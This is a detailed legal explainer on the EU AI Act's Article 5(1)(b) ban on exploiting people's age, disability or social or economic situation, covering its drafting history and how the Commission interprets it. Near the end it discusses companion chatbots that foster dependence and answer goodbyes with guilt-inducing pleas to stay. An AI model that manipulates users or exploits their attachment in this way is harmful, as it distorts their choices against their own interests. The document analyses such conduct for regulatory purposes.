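# The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting people's social or economic situation

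## What does Article 5(1)(b) prohibit, and whom did the first draft leave out?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which companies may sell and use if they meet those requirements. Article 5 lists practices that the Act bans outright, including certain kinds of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build facial recognition databases.

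The second item on that list, Article 5(1)(b), prohibits AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or a group "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The exploitation must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This is the wording in force today, as it appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

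The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, mentioned only age and disability. The final Act added a third ground, a person's social or economic situation. Suppose an online lender trains a model on payment data to find people who have fallen behind on their bills. The system sends them offers on days when their accounts are empty, and words the offers so that a ruinously expensive loan looks like relief. The borrowers are healthy and in their forties, so a ban that covered only age and disability would not apply, however badly they fared. The third ground lets a regulator consider whether the system distorted their choices and how much harm followed.

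### The four conditions

In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, divides the provision into four conditions. The ban applies only if all four are met.

1. Someone must place the AI system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. Placing on the market means making the system available in the EU for the first time, and putting into service means supplying it for first use, including the supplier's own use.
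2. The system must exploit a vulnerability that stems from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Other weaknesses, such as recent grief, do not count on their own.
3. The exploitation must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means a substantial influence on a person's choices and not a trivial one.
4. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to that person or to someone else, or be reasonably likely to do so.

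The last two conditions both require causation. Discussing the neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques, the Future of Privacy Forum argues that the causal link between technique, behaviour and harm is a separate condition. Point (b) has the same structure, because the distortion must occur "in a manner that causes" the harm or makes it reasonably likely. A regulator would have a weak case if a borrower would have taken the same loan from a paper leaflet, even if the loan ruined her.

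The words "or the effect" in the third condition matter a good deal for machine learning. The lender in the example may have told its engineers only to raise the number of accepted offers. If the model then learns that people in arrears accept most readily, and learns how to pressure them, the effect is enough, even though nobody in the company set out to distort anyone's behaviour. *Recital 29*, as the European Commission publishes it, adds that the company need not have intended significant harm either. It does leave room for a defence where the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or mitigate.

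### Who must comply, and what a breach costs

The ban binds providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority in a professional capacity. If a lender buys its model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that builds the model itself is both. Public bodies can be either, so the ban can apply to a welfare office as well as a bank.

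The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, and to providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses their system's output in the EU. It exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, as well as systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes or developed solely for scientific research. Developers who release software under a free and open-source licence are exempt from much of the Act, but they lose that exemption if the system falls under Article 5.

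The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the same date. The Act's chapter on penalties took effect six months later, on 2 August 2025. Until then, companies had to obey the ban, but authorities could not fine them under the Act.

The maximum fine for violating Article 5 is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a group with €2 billion in sales faces a fine of up to €140 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with sales of €4 million risks at most €280,000. These are the highest fines in the Act, which sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

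These are maximum fines, and national authorities or courts set the actual amount. Under the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, they must consider factors such as the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, the offender's profit and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. Intent can therefore affect the fine, even though a breach does not require an intention to harm. Each member state also decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so a welfare office that breaches the ban might be fined in one country but not in another. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to the national market surveillance authority, which polices the Act.

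Lawmakers have since amended Article 5 but kept the 2024 wording of point (b). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Under the amended Act, those bans apply from 2 December 2026.

### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal for a law. The European Parliament, elected by the public, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can each amend the proposal, and it becomes law only when both accept the same text. Member states take six-month turns holding the Council Presidency, which chairs most Council meetings and circulates compromise texts until enough governments can support a common position, called the general approach. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council then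 bargain over the final wording with the Commission's help. A regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, without first being written into national law.

The Act's rules are in its numbered articles, which follow a long preamble of recitals that give the reasons for the rules. A recital creates no obligation by itself, but *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, explains that judges and regulators use recitals to interpret the articles. A recital can therefore help a judge decide what a "social or economic situation" is, but it could not have added that ground to an article that mentioned only age and disability.

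### The proposal of April 2021

Point (b) of the Commission's proposal resembled the final text in outline and differed from it in almost every element.

| Element | Proposal, April 2021 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Whose vulnerability | A specific group of persons | A single person or a specific group |
| Grounds | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, a specific social or economic situation |
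| Link to behaviour | The system exploits the vulnerability "in order to" distort behaviour | Distortion is the objective or the effect |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, which can be financial |

The proposal's grounds alone exclude the borrower in her forties, because debt is not a disability and her trouble has nothing to do with her age. The Leiden Law Blog's *The draft AI Act and children* pointed out that the draft did not refer specifically to children, so "age" might also cover young adults and older people. Even on the broadest reading, though, the vulnerability had to come from the person's age. A pensioner who signed a bad loan because she could not pay for heating would have had to show that her age, not her lack of money, left her open to exploitation. People who had just lost a job faced the same problem.

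The draft's definition of harm also excluded these people. A predatory loan mostly costs the borrower money, but the proposal covered only physical and psychological harm, so an authority would have needed evidence of something like a breakdown. If legislators had added social or economic situation as a third ground and changed nothing else, the ban would have covered indebted people but not financial loss, their most common injury.

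In *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, asked lawmakers to count economic harm and to extend point (b) beyond children and disabled people. It was concerned less with the poor than with consumers whom companies profile and target with personalised persuasion, and with people in a temporary state of weakness, such as grief or emotional distress. The final law covers economic harm, as BEUC wanted, but its grounds for vulnerability in point (b) include neither a persuasion profile nor bereavement.

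The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the proposal, named children and persons with disabilities as examples of vulnerable groups. It said that other manipulative or exploitative practices affecting adults "could be covered" by data protection, consumer protection and digital services law, which ensure that people are properly informed and can choose not to be subject to profiling. The first draft therefore seems to have omitted indebted adults because the Commission deliberately left their protection to other laws.

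It is doubtful that this division would have worked well. Information and a right to refuse are useful to a person who does not understand an offer or does not know that a company has profiled her, but much less useful to someone who understands a loan's interest rate and accepts it because the rent is due. Part of the legal protection was also not yet in place, because the Digital Services Act, which the memorandum cites among related measures, was itself still a proposal in April 2021.

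### Two other descriptions of vulnerability

EU consumer law had by then used a list of vulnerabilities for more than fifteen years. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC), authorities normally judge a sales practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. Article 5(3) makes an exception for practices likely to distort the economic behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the trader could reasonably have foreseen this effect, authorities must judge the practice from the standpoint of an average member of that group.

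The directive's list was wider than the Commission's draft of point (b) because it included credulity, which can affect a healthy adult of any age. It still did not include the borrower's poverty, since being poor is different from being easily fooled. The directive's recital 19 introduces the three characteristics with "such as", which leaves some room to argue for others. Hardship can also matter under Article 9, on aggressive selling, where authorities consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a specific misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

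That partly supports the Commission's appeal to existing law. But the directive covers only dealings between traders and consumers, and an employer or a benefits agency could exploit hardship as readily as a shop. The average-consumer standard may also be of little use, as the Future of Privacy Forum observes, when an AI system writes highly personalised messages to manipulate one individual.

The other description of vulnerability was in the AI proposal itself. Article 7 let the Commission add new uses to the list of high-risk systems after weighing eight factors listed in Article 7(2). One was whether the people at risk were in a vulnerable position in relation to the system's user, in particular because of an imbalance of "power, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age". That wording covered the indebted borrower, but the drafters did not include it in the Article 5 ban.

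The difference has a reasonable explanation. Article 7(2) instructed the Commission to weigh economic and social circumstances as one consideration within one of eight criteria, and no company had to apply that consideration to its own conduct. The Commission would then publish an amendment to the list of high-risk systems, which the Parliament or the Council could block. A company would learn from the amended list whether its product was high-risk, and if so, it would have to meet a set of requirements before it could continue selling the product.

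Under a ban, each provider and deployer must judge in advance whether its system exploits a protected vulnerability. Under the 2021 proposal, a wrong judgement could lead to a fine of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. EU courts expect rules that carry penalties to be clear enough for people to know beforehand what conduct could be penalised. "Economic or social circumstances" is a difficult phrase by that standard, because everybody has some. Article 7(2) limited the phrase by a comparison with the system's user. A ban that borrowed the phrase would need its own limit, and the word "specific" in the final text can be read as providing one.

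Concern about vague wording only partly explains why the first draft left out social and economic situation. Vague language in one condition matters less when the others are demanding, and even the 2021 draft required both a material distortion of behaviour and harm. National authorities have also, since 2007, enforced with penalties a directive that uses the term "credulity", which is hardly more precise than "economic circumstances". In its memorandum, the European Commission explained the omission by pointing to other laws, not to legal certainty. Seven months after the proposal, governments in the Council were discussing a text that added social and economic situation to the ban.

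## How did "social or economic situation" enter the law?

In written comments that the Council circulated on 3 November 2021, Austria proposed adding "or social or economic situation" to point (b). By the end of that month Slovenia, which then held the Council Presidency, had put the same words into its compromise text. The Council later narrowed the phrase by adding the word "specific", and the Parliament obtained a broader definition of harm.

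| Version | Whose vulnerability | Social or economic ground | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | A group | None | Physical or psychological |
| Austria's suggestion, autumn 2021 | A group or an individual | "social or economic situation" | "material and unjustified" |
| Presidency compromise text, November 2021 | A group | "social or economic situation" | Physical or psychological |
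| General approach, December 2022 | A group | "a specific social or economic situation" | Physical or psychological |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | A person or a group | "social or economic situation", beside "known or predicted personality traits" | "significant harm" |
| Final Act, 2024 | A person or a group | "a specific social or economic situation" | "significant harm" |

### Who asked for the words?

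National officials examined the bill in the Council's Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) lists eight meetings under Slovenia's presidency, from 6 July to 16 November 2021. In October the presidency asked for written comments on the first 29 articles, and it reported that 18 member states replied.

Austria's reply, in the Council of the EU's *AT comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), split point (b) into two parts. The first protected groups vulnerable because of their age, disability or "social or economic situation". The second protected any individual whose vulnerabilities were characteristic of their "known or predicted personality or social or economic situation". Austria also wanted to replace physical or psychological harm with "material and unjustified harm", so that the ban would cover economic harm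 without reaching too far.

Austria explained most of these changes. It wanted to protect individuals because data analysis can uncover very personal traits. It cited studies, some commissioned by the European Commission, as evidence that anyone can become vulnerable in some situations. It also asked to delete "physical or mental" before "disability" so that the ban would cover all disabilities. But it gave no separate reason for adding social or economic situation.

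No other government proposed the phrase in the published parts of the Council of the EU's *Consolidated table of comments* (2021), which compiles replies from 17 member states. A companion table, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), adds replies from Hungary and Ireland and further remarks from France, but contains no published comment on point (b). The Council removed passages from both tables before releasing them, so another government may have made the same request. Austria is still the most likely source, because the Presidency said it had worked from the written submissions and its wording matches Austria's exactly.

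Austria's ideas closely resemble those of Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna. In an undated set of slides, *The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act from a consumer policy perspective*, she recommended that point (b) cover individual vulnerabilities, social and economic vulnerabilities and "any infliction of significant harm". She also called for bans on total surveillance and on certain processing of brain data, a way to update the list of prohibitions, and a reference to prohibitions in other laws. Austria asked for all of these. So much overlap suggests that one drew on the other or that they had a common source, but it is unclear which was written first.

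Wendehorst wrote in the abstract of her study, *The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act COM (2021) 206*, that the Commission's draft seemed to overlook consumers, partly because its bans on manipulation and exploitation were narrow. According to *Trustworthy AI not without consumer protection*, a report by AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, she also called the list of prohibited practices too narrow at an event. BEUC, which made similar requests in 2021, also wanted the ban to cover manipulation that resulted from reasonably foreseeable misuse of a system, not only from its intended purpose.

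### What other governments wanted

Poland's position was the closest to Austria's. In the Council of the EU's table, it asked for Article 5 to recognise "other types of sensitivities" and damage to economic interests, and suggested the Commission's guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive as a model. But it also warned against overprotection, saying that a recommendation system that stopped showing certain products to older people to avoid the ban could exclude them because of their age. Poland added that a system may not know who is disabled, and that a duty to protect disabled users might require it to collect confidential information about them.

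Both warnings also apply to the third ground. A lender trying not to exploit people in debt may have to find out who is in debt, and may find it simplest to comply by offering those people nothing.

Governments disagreed more sharply about harm and intent:

- Slovakia wanted to delete the harm condition altogether, because it considered the condition unnecessary and hard to prove.
- Sweden wanted to add "material" harm, which would include financial loss, but to limit the ban to intentional distortion. It hoped in this way to reduce the risk that the Act would cover social media.
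- Estonia wanted to keep the harm condition but to make clear that a provider need not have intended the harm. An intention to distort behaviour would be enough.
- Spain proposed "reasonably likely" in place of "likely", because it found the original wording too open.

Denmark considered the categories in Article 5 very broad and wanted to limit them to practices that existing law did not address. Czechia asked for practical examples in the recitals and for proof that EU law did not already prohibit the same conduct. The Presidency received requests to widen the ban and requests to narrow it, sometimes from the same government.

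### Slovenia's compromise text

Slovenia completed the first redraft on 29 November 2021. In the covering note to the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), it wrote that point (b) "now also covers persons who are vulnerable due to their social or economic situation", but gave no reason. It had included almost the same sentence in a progress report sent to ambassadors a week earlier. It did not explain the change there either, although it did explain why it was extending the ban on social scoring to private companies.

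The draft combined suggestions from several governments, including Austria's new ground and Spain's phrase "reasonably likely", which is still in the Act. Slovenia went further on intent than Estonia had asked. Under its text, a system could breach the ban if it had either the "objective" or "the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. Recital 16 added that the provider or user need not have intended the harm, although Sweden had argued for the opposite.

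Slovenia did not accept requests from Austria, Sweden and Poland to include economic harm. An indebted borrower now belonged to a protected group, but the ban covered an AI system that pushed her into a ruinous loan only if she also suffered, or was reasonably likely to suffer, physical or psychological harm.

The Presidency dealt with financial loss in recital 16, which described the ban as complementary to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. That directive already prohibited unfair practices that cause consumers economic or financial harm, whether or not the trader uses AI. The Commission had originally made a similar argument for relying on other laws to protect most adults, and the Presidency's approach left the same gap for people who are not dealing with a trader as consumers.

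Suppose a delivery company's app identifies couriers who are behind on their rent and offers them bonuses for riding on icy roads. A courier who took the bonus because he needed the money, then broke his leg, would have had a case under Slovenia's draft. If the app had used the same information only to get him to accept lower pay, the draft would not have covered his purely financial loss. The directive would not have helped him either, because he deals with the company as a worker, not as a consumer.

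The third ground still had some effect under this narrow definition of harm. Debt can damage a person's mental health, and recital 16 included harm that "may be accumulated over time". A borrower who became seriously depressed after months of targeted loan offers might have met the condition.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Vincenzo Tiani responded in December 2021 in the Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*. They highlighted two changes to the bans on manipulation and exploitation: the shift from intention to effect, and the extension to social and economic conditions. They considered the second more important. They also noted that the distortion of behaviour still had to produce "psycho-physical damages".

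### Where "specific" and the recital's examples came from

The next changes came in 2022, when France and then Czechia held the Presidency. According to the Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022), Slovenia had redrafted only Articles 1 to 7 and some annexes. France redrafted the rest and presented the first complete compromise in June. The civil liberties group Statewatch published the French text with a notice, *EU*, which describes the latest changes in the text as mostly to the recitals. Czechia held a policy debate in July and then produced further versions, and the Council adopted its general approach on 6 December.

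The ban in the general approach covered vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". Recital 16 described such a situation as one likely to make people more vulnerable to exploitation, and gave the examples of "persons living in extreme poverty, ethnic or religious minorities". Slovenia's draft had neither the word "specific" nor these examples, so the Council must have added them during the following year.

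In a covering note from late 2022, the Council of the EU still described point (b) as covering people "vulnerable due to their social or economic situation", without the new adjective. The narrower wording was most likely meant to provide legal certainty, since several governments had complained in 2021 that the terms of Article 5 were too vague for companies and authorities to apply.

The Council may have added the examples partly in response to the same complaints, since Czechia and Poland had both asked for examples in the recitals. However, they had asked for examples of prohibited conduct, whereas the Council listed groups of vulnerable people. A company could learn from the new recital that the ban protected people in extreme poverty, but not which sales methods it had to avoid. It is harder to explain why the Council included ethnic and religious minorities, because no government mentioned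 them in its published comments on point (b), and belonging to a minority is not in itself an economic hardship.

The Council's general approach, which came a year after Slovenia's draft, defined the protected people more carefully but still required physical or psychological harm. It therefore did not cover purely financial loss, which was the loss these people were most likely to suffer.

### The Parliament's version

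The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It extended point (b) to the vulnerabilities of "a person or a specific group of persons" and replaced physical or psychological harm with "significant harm".

The new harm condition covered more kinds of harm but required the harm to be more serious. It could include the loss of a borrower's savings, which the Council's text excluded. Slight psychological harm, which might have been enough under the earlier drafts, would no longer be enough. Austria had proposed a similar change in 2021, which would have included economic harm but only where the harm was "material and unjustified".

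The Parliament also protected people who were vulnerable because of their "known or predicted personality traits or social or economic situation". Austria had suggested nearly the same wording for individuals, but Slovenia had left it out. The reference to personality may have come from the Commission's own ban on social scoring, which already mentioned "known or predicted personal or personality characteristics". But Austria had paired personality with social or economic situation in the same order, so its proposal, or a text related to it, probably influenced the Parliament's amendment.

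The Parliament's version also introduced its list with "including", so personality, age, ability and social or economic situation were only examples of vulnerabilities. A court could have recognised others, perhaps recent bereavement. The Council's version protected only vulnerabilities "due to" one of its listed grounds, so a court could interpret those grounds generously but not add to them.

### What negotiators kept from each side

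Negotiators for the three institutions began their closed meetings, known as trilogues, on the day of the Parliament's vote. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) lists three further rounds in July and October 2023. The negotiators reached a political agreement in December.

Point (b) combines the Council's list of grounds with the Parliament's definition of harm. The final wording, as quoted in a May blog post by Oxford University Press (2024), covers the vulnerabilities of "a person or a specific group of persons" due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The Parliament contributed the protection of individuals, and the Council contributed the word "specific" and the closed list. Both institutions had already accepted that an effect on behaviour could be enough, even without an intention to distort it.

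The Parliament gave up its proposal to cover personality traits. This was a substantial concession, because a system that profiles people can detect impulsiveness or anxiety in someone who is neither old, disabled nor poor. BEUC had been most worried about persuasion tailored to such traits. Under the Parliament's wording, point (b) would have been a fairly general ban on exploiting psychological weaknesses, with the harm condition as its main limit. The Council's list kept it limited to people in defined circumstances.

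Including individuals made the ban easier to apply to modern AI systems, which often target one person at a time. Under the general approach, an authority would have had to connect the victim to a specific group with a shared vulnerability. Under the final text, it can consider one person's situation directly if the vulnerability comes from a listed ground. *Groups of persons in the proposed AI Act amendments* calls the addition of groups as potentially affected parties a major novelty of the amendments. Point (b), however, protected groups from the start and individuals only after the Parliament's amendment.

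Recital 29 of the final Act, which replaced recital 16, also counts serious damage to a person's financial interests as significant harm. It keeps a passage on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive from Slovenia's 2021 draft, where the passage helped to explain why the ban did not need to cover economic harm. Now that serious financial harm counts, the passage means that a predatory loan to a consumer can breach both laws.

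National governments extended the ban in point (b) to social and economic situation a year and a half before the Parliament adopted its position. The Parliament then made the extension useful to people whose losses were financial. The Parliament is often credited with making the Act stricter, and *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) concludes that it made more amendments to the Commission's proposal than the Council did, and more restrictive ones. The history of point (b) only partly fits that conclusion, since the governments acted first.

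### The 2026 amendments

When lawmakers added new bans to Article 5 in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, they left point (b) unchanged. It still has the wording that negotiators agreed in 2023, including an adjective that the Council added without publishing an explanation. Keeping the wording is only weak evidence that lawmakers approved of it, because the prohibitions had applied for little more than a year when they negotiated, and much of the dispute was about other parts of the Act. In the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (April 2026), for example, the Presidency offered the Parliament a compromise on how the high-risk rules should apply to products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

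## Who is in a "specific social or economic situation"?

The Act does not define the phrase. None of the 68 definitions in Article 3 concerns human vulnerability, as *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Oxford University Press, May 2024) pointed out. The European Commission gave the fullest official reading in February 2025, in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*. Its answer on people who have just lost a job is fairly clear, but its answers on lonely people, minorities and proxies are more open to dispute.

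### The status of the guidelines

The Commission published the guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. It had approved the text but not formally adopted it. Adoption was to follow translation into all the EU's official languages, according to heise online's *AI Act in practice*. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reports that all the language versions have been available since 29 July 2025. The European Commission's final text has the same date, so the Commission most likely adopted it that day. The Commission has promised regular reviews, but in June 2026 its download page, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), listed no revised version.

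The guidelines are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. It could do so if, for example, a company challenged a fine and a national court referred a question to it. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that the guidelines bind the Commission itself unless it can justify departing from them. This gives companies limited protection, because national authorities do most of the enforcement.

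Those authorities will probably follow the Commission anyway. The Bundesnetzagentur based its overview of the prohibitions on the Commission's guidelines, though it seems to have made a copying error. Under point (b), it lists the conditions for point (a), the ban on manipulative techniques, and so omits vulnerability.

Enforcement had not yet clarified whom the ban covers by the spring of 2026. In May, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) noted that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026, a year after the chapter on penalties, and that governments were still designating authorities. Most member states that took part in the consultation saw no need to amend Article 5 yet, partly because they had no concrete cases to judge it by.

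### How the Commission defines the third ground

The European Commission reads "vulnerabilities" broadly to include cognitive, emotional, physical and other kinds of susceptibility that can affect a person's decisions. But the susceptibility must result from the person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation.

The Commission interprets "specific" as referring to "a legal status or membership to a specific vulnerable social or economic group". A borrower therefore needs to show that her circumstances place her in a recognisable group, but not that they are unusual. This slightly narrows the protection that the Parliament won for individuals, because under the guidelines a single person qualifies by belonging to a group.

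| Situation | Position in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Extreme poverty | Included, as an example from recital 29 |
| Belonging to an ethnic or religious minority | Included, as an example from recital 29 |
| Temporary unemployment, over-indebtedness, migration status | May be included |
| Loneliness, "grievances" | Outside point (b), but possibly within point (a) |

The examples in recital 29 are not exhaustive. The Commission also discusses migrants and refugees, who often lack a stable legal status, and imagines a chatbot that detects migrants' discontent and pushes them towards extremist views. The chatbot need not be aimed at migrants, since only some of its users in the example are migrants.

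Before the guidelines appeared, it was unclear whether temporary difficulties counted. Galli and Novelli (2024) raised this question about temporary unemployment, recent migration and short-term financial crises in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*. They noted that Article 7(2), on adding new high-risk uses, refers to economic or social "circumstances", which suggests that temporary conditions matter there, while "specific situation" could imply something more lasting.

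The Commission reads the third ground as covering mainly "relatively stable and long-term characteristics", but says transient circumstances "may" qualify too. This more generous reading is sensible because people are often easiest to exploit in the first weeks after losing a job, when bills keep coming and benefits have not started. If the law required lasting unemployment, it would protect them only after much of the damage was done.

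Galli and Novelli also complained that Article 5 does not address combined vulnerabilities, such as those of a child who lives in poverty. The Commission has since accepted that a system can exploit several vulnerabilities at once and treats this as a possible aggravating factor.

The ban does not cover everyone in real difficulty. A man who needs €800 for a car repair a week before payday may be desperate, but the bill gives him no legal status and does not obviously make him a member of a vulnerable group. An Oxford University Press publication lists other "striking" omissions: victims of gender-based violence, employees, patients without disabilities, gamblers and people with addictions, including to social media. Reading "disability" broadly would not help most of them, because the Act takes its definition from a directive that requires a long-term impairment.

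The guidelines give some people on that list a stronger claim to protection. A gambler with heavy debts may qualify as over-indebted, but his susceptibility must come from the debt. If a casino app exploits only his compulsion to gamble, point (b) probably does not apply. If the app detects that he owes money and shows him a message saying that one more night could clear the balance, point (b) might apply. Employment is a legal status, so a literal reading could include every worker in the EU, but the Commission also requires the situation to make people more vulnerable to exploitation, and an ordinary job hardly does that by itself.

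### Is the phrase clear enough for a ban?

The essay from Oxford University Press accepted that Article 5 needs a clearer list than Article 7(2), which only guides the Commission, but argued that the phrase "social or economic situation" is "anything but" clear.

The guidelines only partly answer the objection. A company that relied on them could still lose in court, and the Commission insists on case-by-case assessment and calls its examples indicative. It says only that temporary unemployment "may" qualify, so a lender cannot tell whether a customer who is between jobs for six weeks belongs to the protected group.

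A defender of the phrase can answer that EU courts allow a penal rule to leave some doubt. Its terms can be general if a company can work out, with a lawyer's help if necessary, what conduct could bring a penalty. Any lender can work out that people in extreme poverty qualify, and since February 2025 lenders have had fair warning about people deep in debt. The conditions on distortion and harm also mean that fewer companies have to decide doubtful cases.

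That is a good answer for most companies, but "material" and "significant" are also matters of degree, so a company in a borderline case may have to make three uncertain judgements. A court would probably uphold the phrase in a case about poverty or serious debt. A fine that depended on counting the customer between two jobs would be easier to challenge. Legislators could have avoided the problem with a fixed list of statuses, such as receiving a particular benefit, but a company could then have targeted people just outside the list.

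### Can a conversation with a chatbot be a "social situation"?

Many scholars of vulnerability dislike the Act's approach of protecting listed groups. Martha Fineman, a legal theorist, argues that vulnerability is universal, because everyone has a body and can suffer injury and misfortune. The bioethicist Florencia Luna prefers to think of vulnerability as layers, some temporary, that can overlap in the same person. On either view, a law that divides people into the vulnerable and the rest misdescribes them. Oxford University Press argued similarly in its essay, which praised Article 7(2) for treating vulnerability as a position relative to someone more powerful, not as a label.

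Galli and Novelli tried to bring the universal view into Article 5 through the words "specific social situation". They start with research on human-computer interaction, which suggests that using an AI system can itself make a person vulnerable. How vulnerable depends on the system's design: its purpose, setting, autonomy, way of communicating and appearance. A virtual therapist, for example, can foster emotional dependence.

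Galli and Novelli then turn to social psychology. Michael Argyle, Adrian Furnham and Jean Ann Graham described social situations by nine features, including goals, roles, rules, language and physical setting. A conversation with an AI system has many of these features. The system may act as an adviser or companion, the user as a learner or dependant, and the interface provides the setting. Galli and Novelli conclude that such an interaction can count as a "specific social situation", so providers and deployers would have to assess whether their designs make users vulnerable, and might have to monitor how people interact with the system.

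There is some evidence for the premise. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 3,532 participants in which relationship-oriented AI increased emotional attachment. Participants assigned to more frequent AI use reported no measurable gain in well-being, but a stronger desire to keep using it. If a product can produce attachment in people who did not have it before, a list of pre-existing conditions will miss part of the problem. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* calls these "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop over many conversations and which nobody can fully specify beforehand.

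The legal argument is half convincing. Article 5 refers to a "social or economic" situation, so a social situation alone should be enough. Recital 29 supports this by including religious minorities, whose members need not be poor. The European Commission's guidelines mostly shorten the phrase to "socio-economic situation", which hides the distinction and fits badly with the Commission's own inclusion of religious minorities.

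Extending "social" further, to cover any interaction with AI, is much harder to defend. Both examples in recital 29 describe a person's place in society before she encounters the system. If using a chatbot were enough, every chatbot user would be in a "specific" situation, and the list of three grounds would no longer limit the ban. Galli and Novelli could reply that only some designs create real dependence, and that authorities would assess each one separately. But this would turn point (b) into a general ban on harmful dependence. The Parliament's open-ended list came closer to such a ban, and the negotiators dropped it.

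A court could reject Galli and Novelli's theory and still decide that a lonely man with no friends or family is in a specific social situation. The Commission, however, excludes loneliness and "grievances" (perhaps meaning grief) because any person may experience them and they are "not specific from a socio-economic perspective".

The first reason is weak because anyone can also lose a job, and the Commission is willing to include temporary unemployment. The second is better because unemployment, debt and migration status are economic or legal circumstances that an outsider can usually verify, whereas loneliness is a feeling that can affect a well-paid manager with a large family. To include loneliness, a court would need some observable test, such as prolonged isolation, and neither the Act nor the recital provides one.

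This exclusion matters most for companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or therapists. Point (b) still protects some lonely users on other grounds, such as age. The Commission recognises that children form attachments to AI systems easily, and that companies may exploit the isolation of many older people. A lonely 35-year-old without a disability or money troubles has to rely on point (a). That is harder to use because, unlike point (b), it requires that the system deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and that it appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision.

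Goutbeek doubts that point (a) would cover a companion that creates dependence gradually by agreeing with everything. Its users know they are talking to it, so the technique is hardly subliminal. A purpose to manipulate is also hard to prove when the behaviour emerged from training rather than being programmed. Goutbeek also describes a companion that answers a goodbye with guilt-inducing pleas to stay. Point (a) would be easier to apply to that companion, because an authority can identify a particular technique.

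BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), produced with a law clinic at Sciences Po, drew on practical tests of Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. It similarly found that Article 5 has limited reach, partly because it is unclear how to define the prohibited practices. The European Commission was more optimistic in its May 2026 review. It said that companion and mental-support chatbots may fall under both bans if they manipulate users or harmfully exploit vulnerabilities, and it promised to monitor them closely. It did not reconsider loneliness, so among adults its promise about point (b) applies mainly to those who are old, disabled or in hardship.

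### Does the ban protect every member of a minority?

Recital 29 lists "ethnic or religious minorities" next to people in extreme poverty. It is unclear whether every member of such a minority is in a protected situation or only those disadvantaged by their membership. The recital also does not specify how to identify a minority, even though Catholics, for example, are a minority in Sweden and the majority in Poland.

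The guidelines offer support for the inclusive reading. The European Commission equates a specific situation with membership of a vulnerable group and describes the aim of point (b) as "to protect all individuals belonging to the specific vulnerable groups". It also presumes that people in the listed groups "in principle" have less capacity to recognise or resist exploitation. On this reading, a wealthy surgeon from an ethnic minority belongs to the protected group without having to prove any disadvantage.

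Other passages support the narrower reading. The recital describes the situation as one likely to make people more vulnerable to exploitation, and the Commission explains the third ground in terms of "disadvantaged" people with fewer resources and lower digital literacy. The Commission also says that socio-economic status and ethnic origin "might intersect", which would be an odd remark if ethnic origin were always a socio-economic situation. The Bundesnetzagentur likewise says the ban protects people in "precarious" social or economic situations, and the surgeon's situation is not precarious.

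The inclusive reading also seems to have the unpleasant implication that members of a minority are worse at looking after themselves, whatever their education or income. Its defenders can reply that point (b) restricts companies and takes no choices away from the people it protects. Requiring proof of disadvantage would also burden victims and miss exploitation unrelated to poverty.

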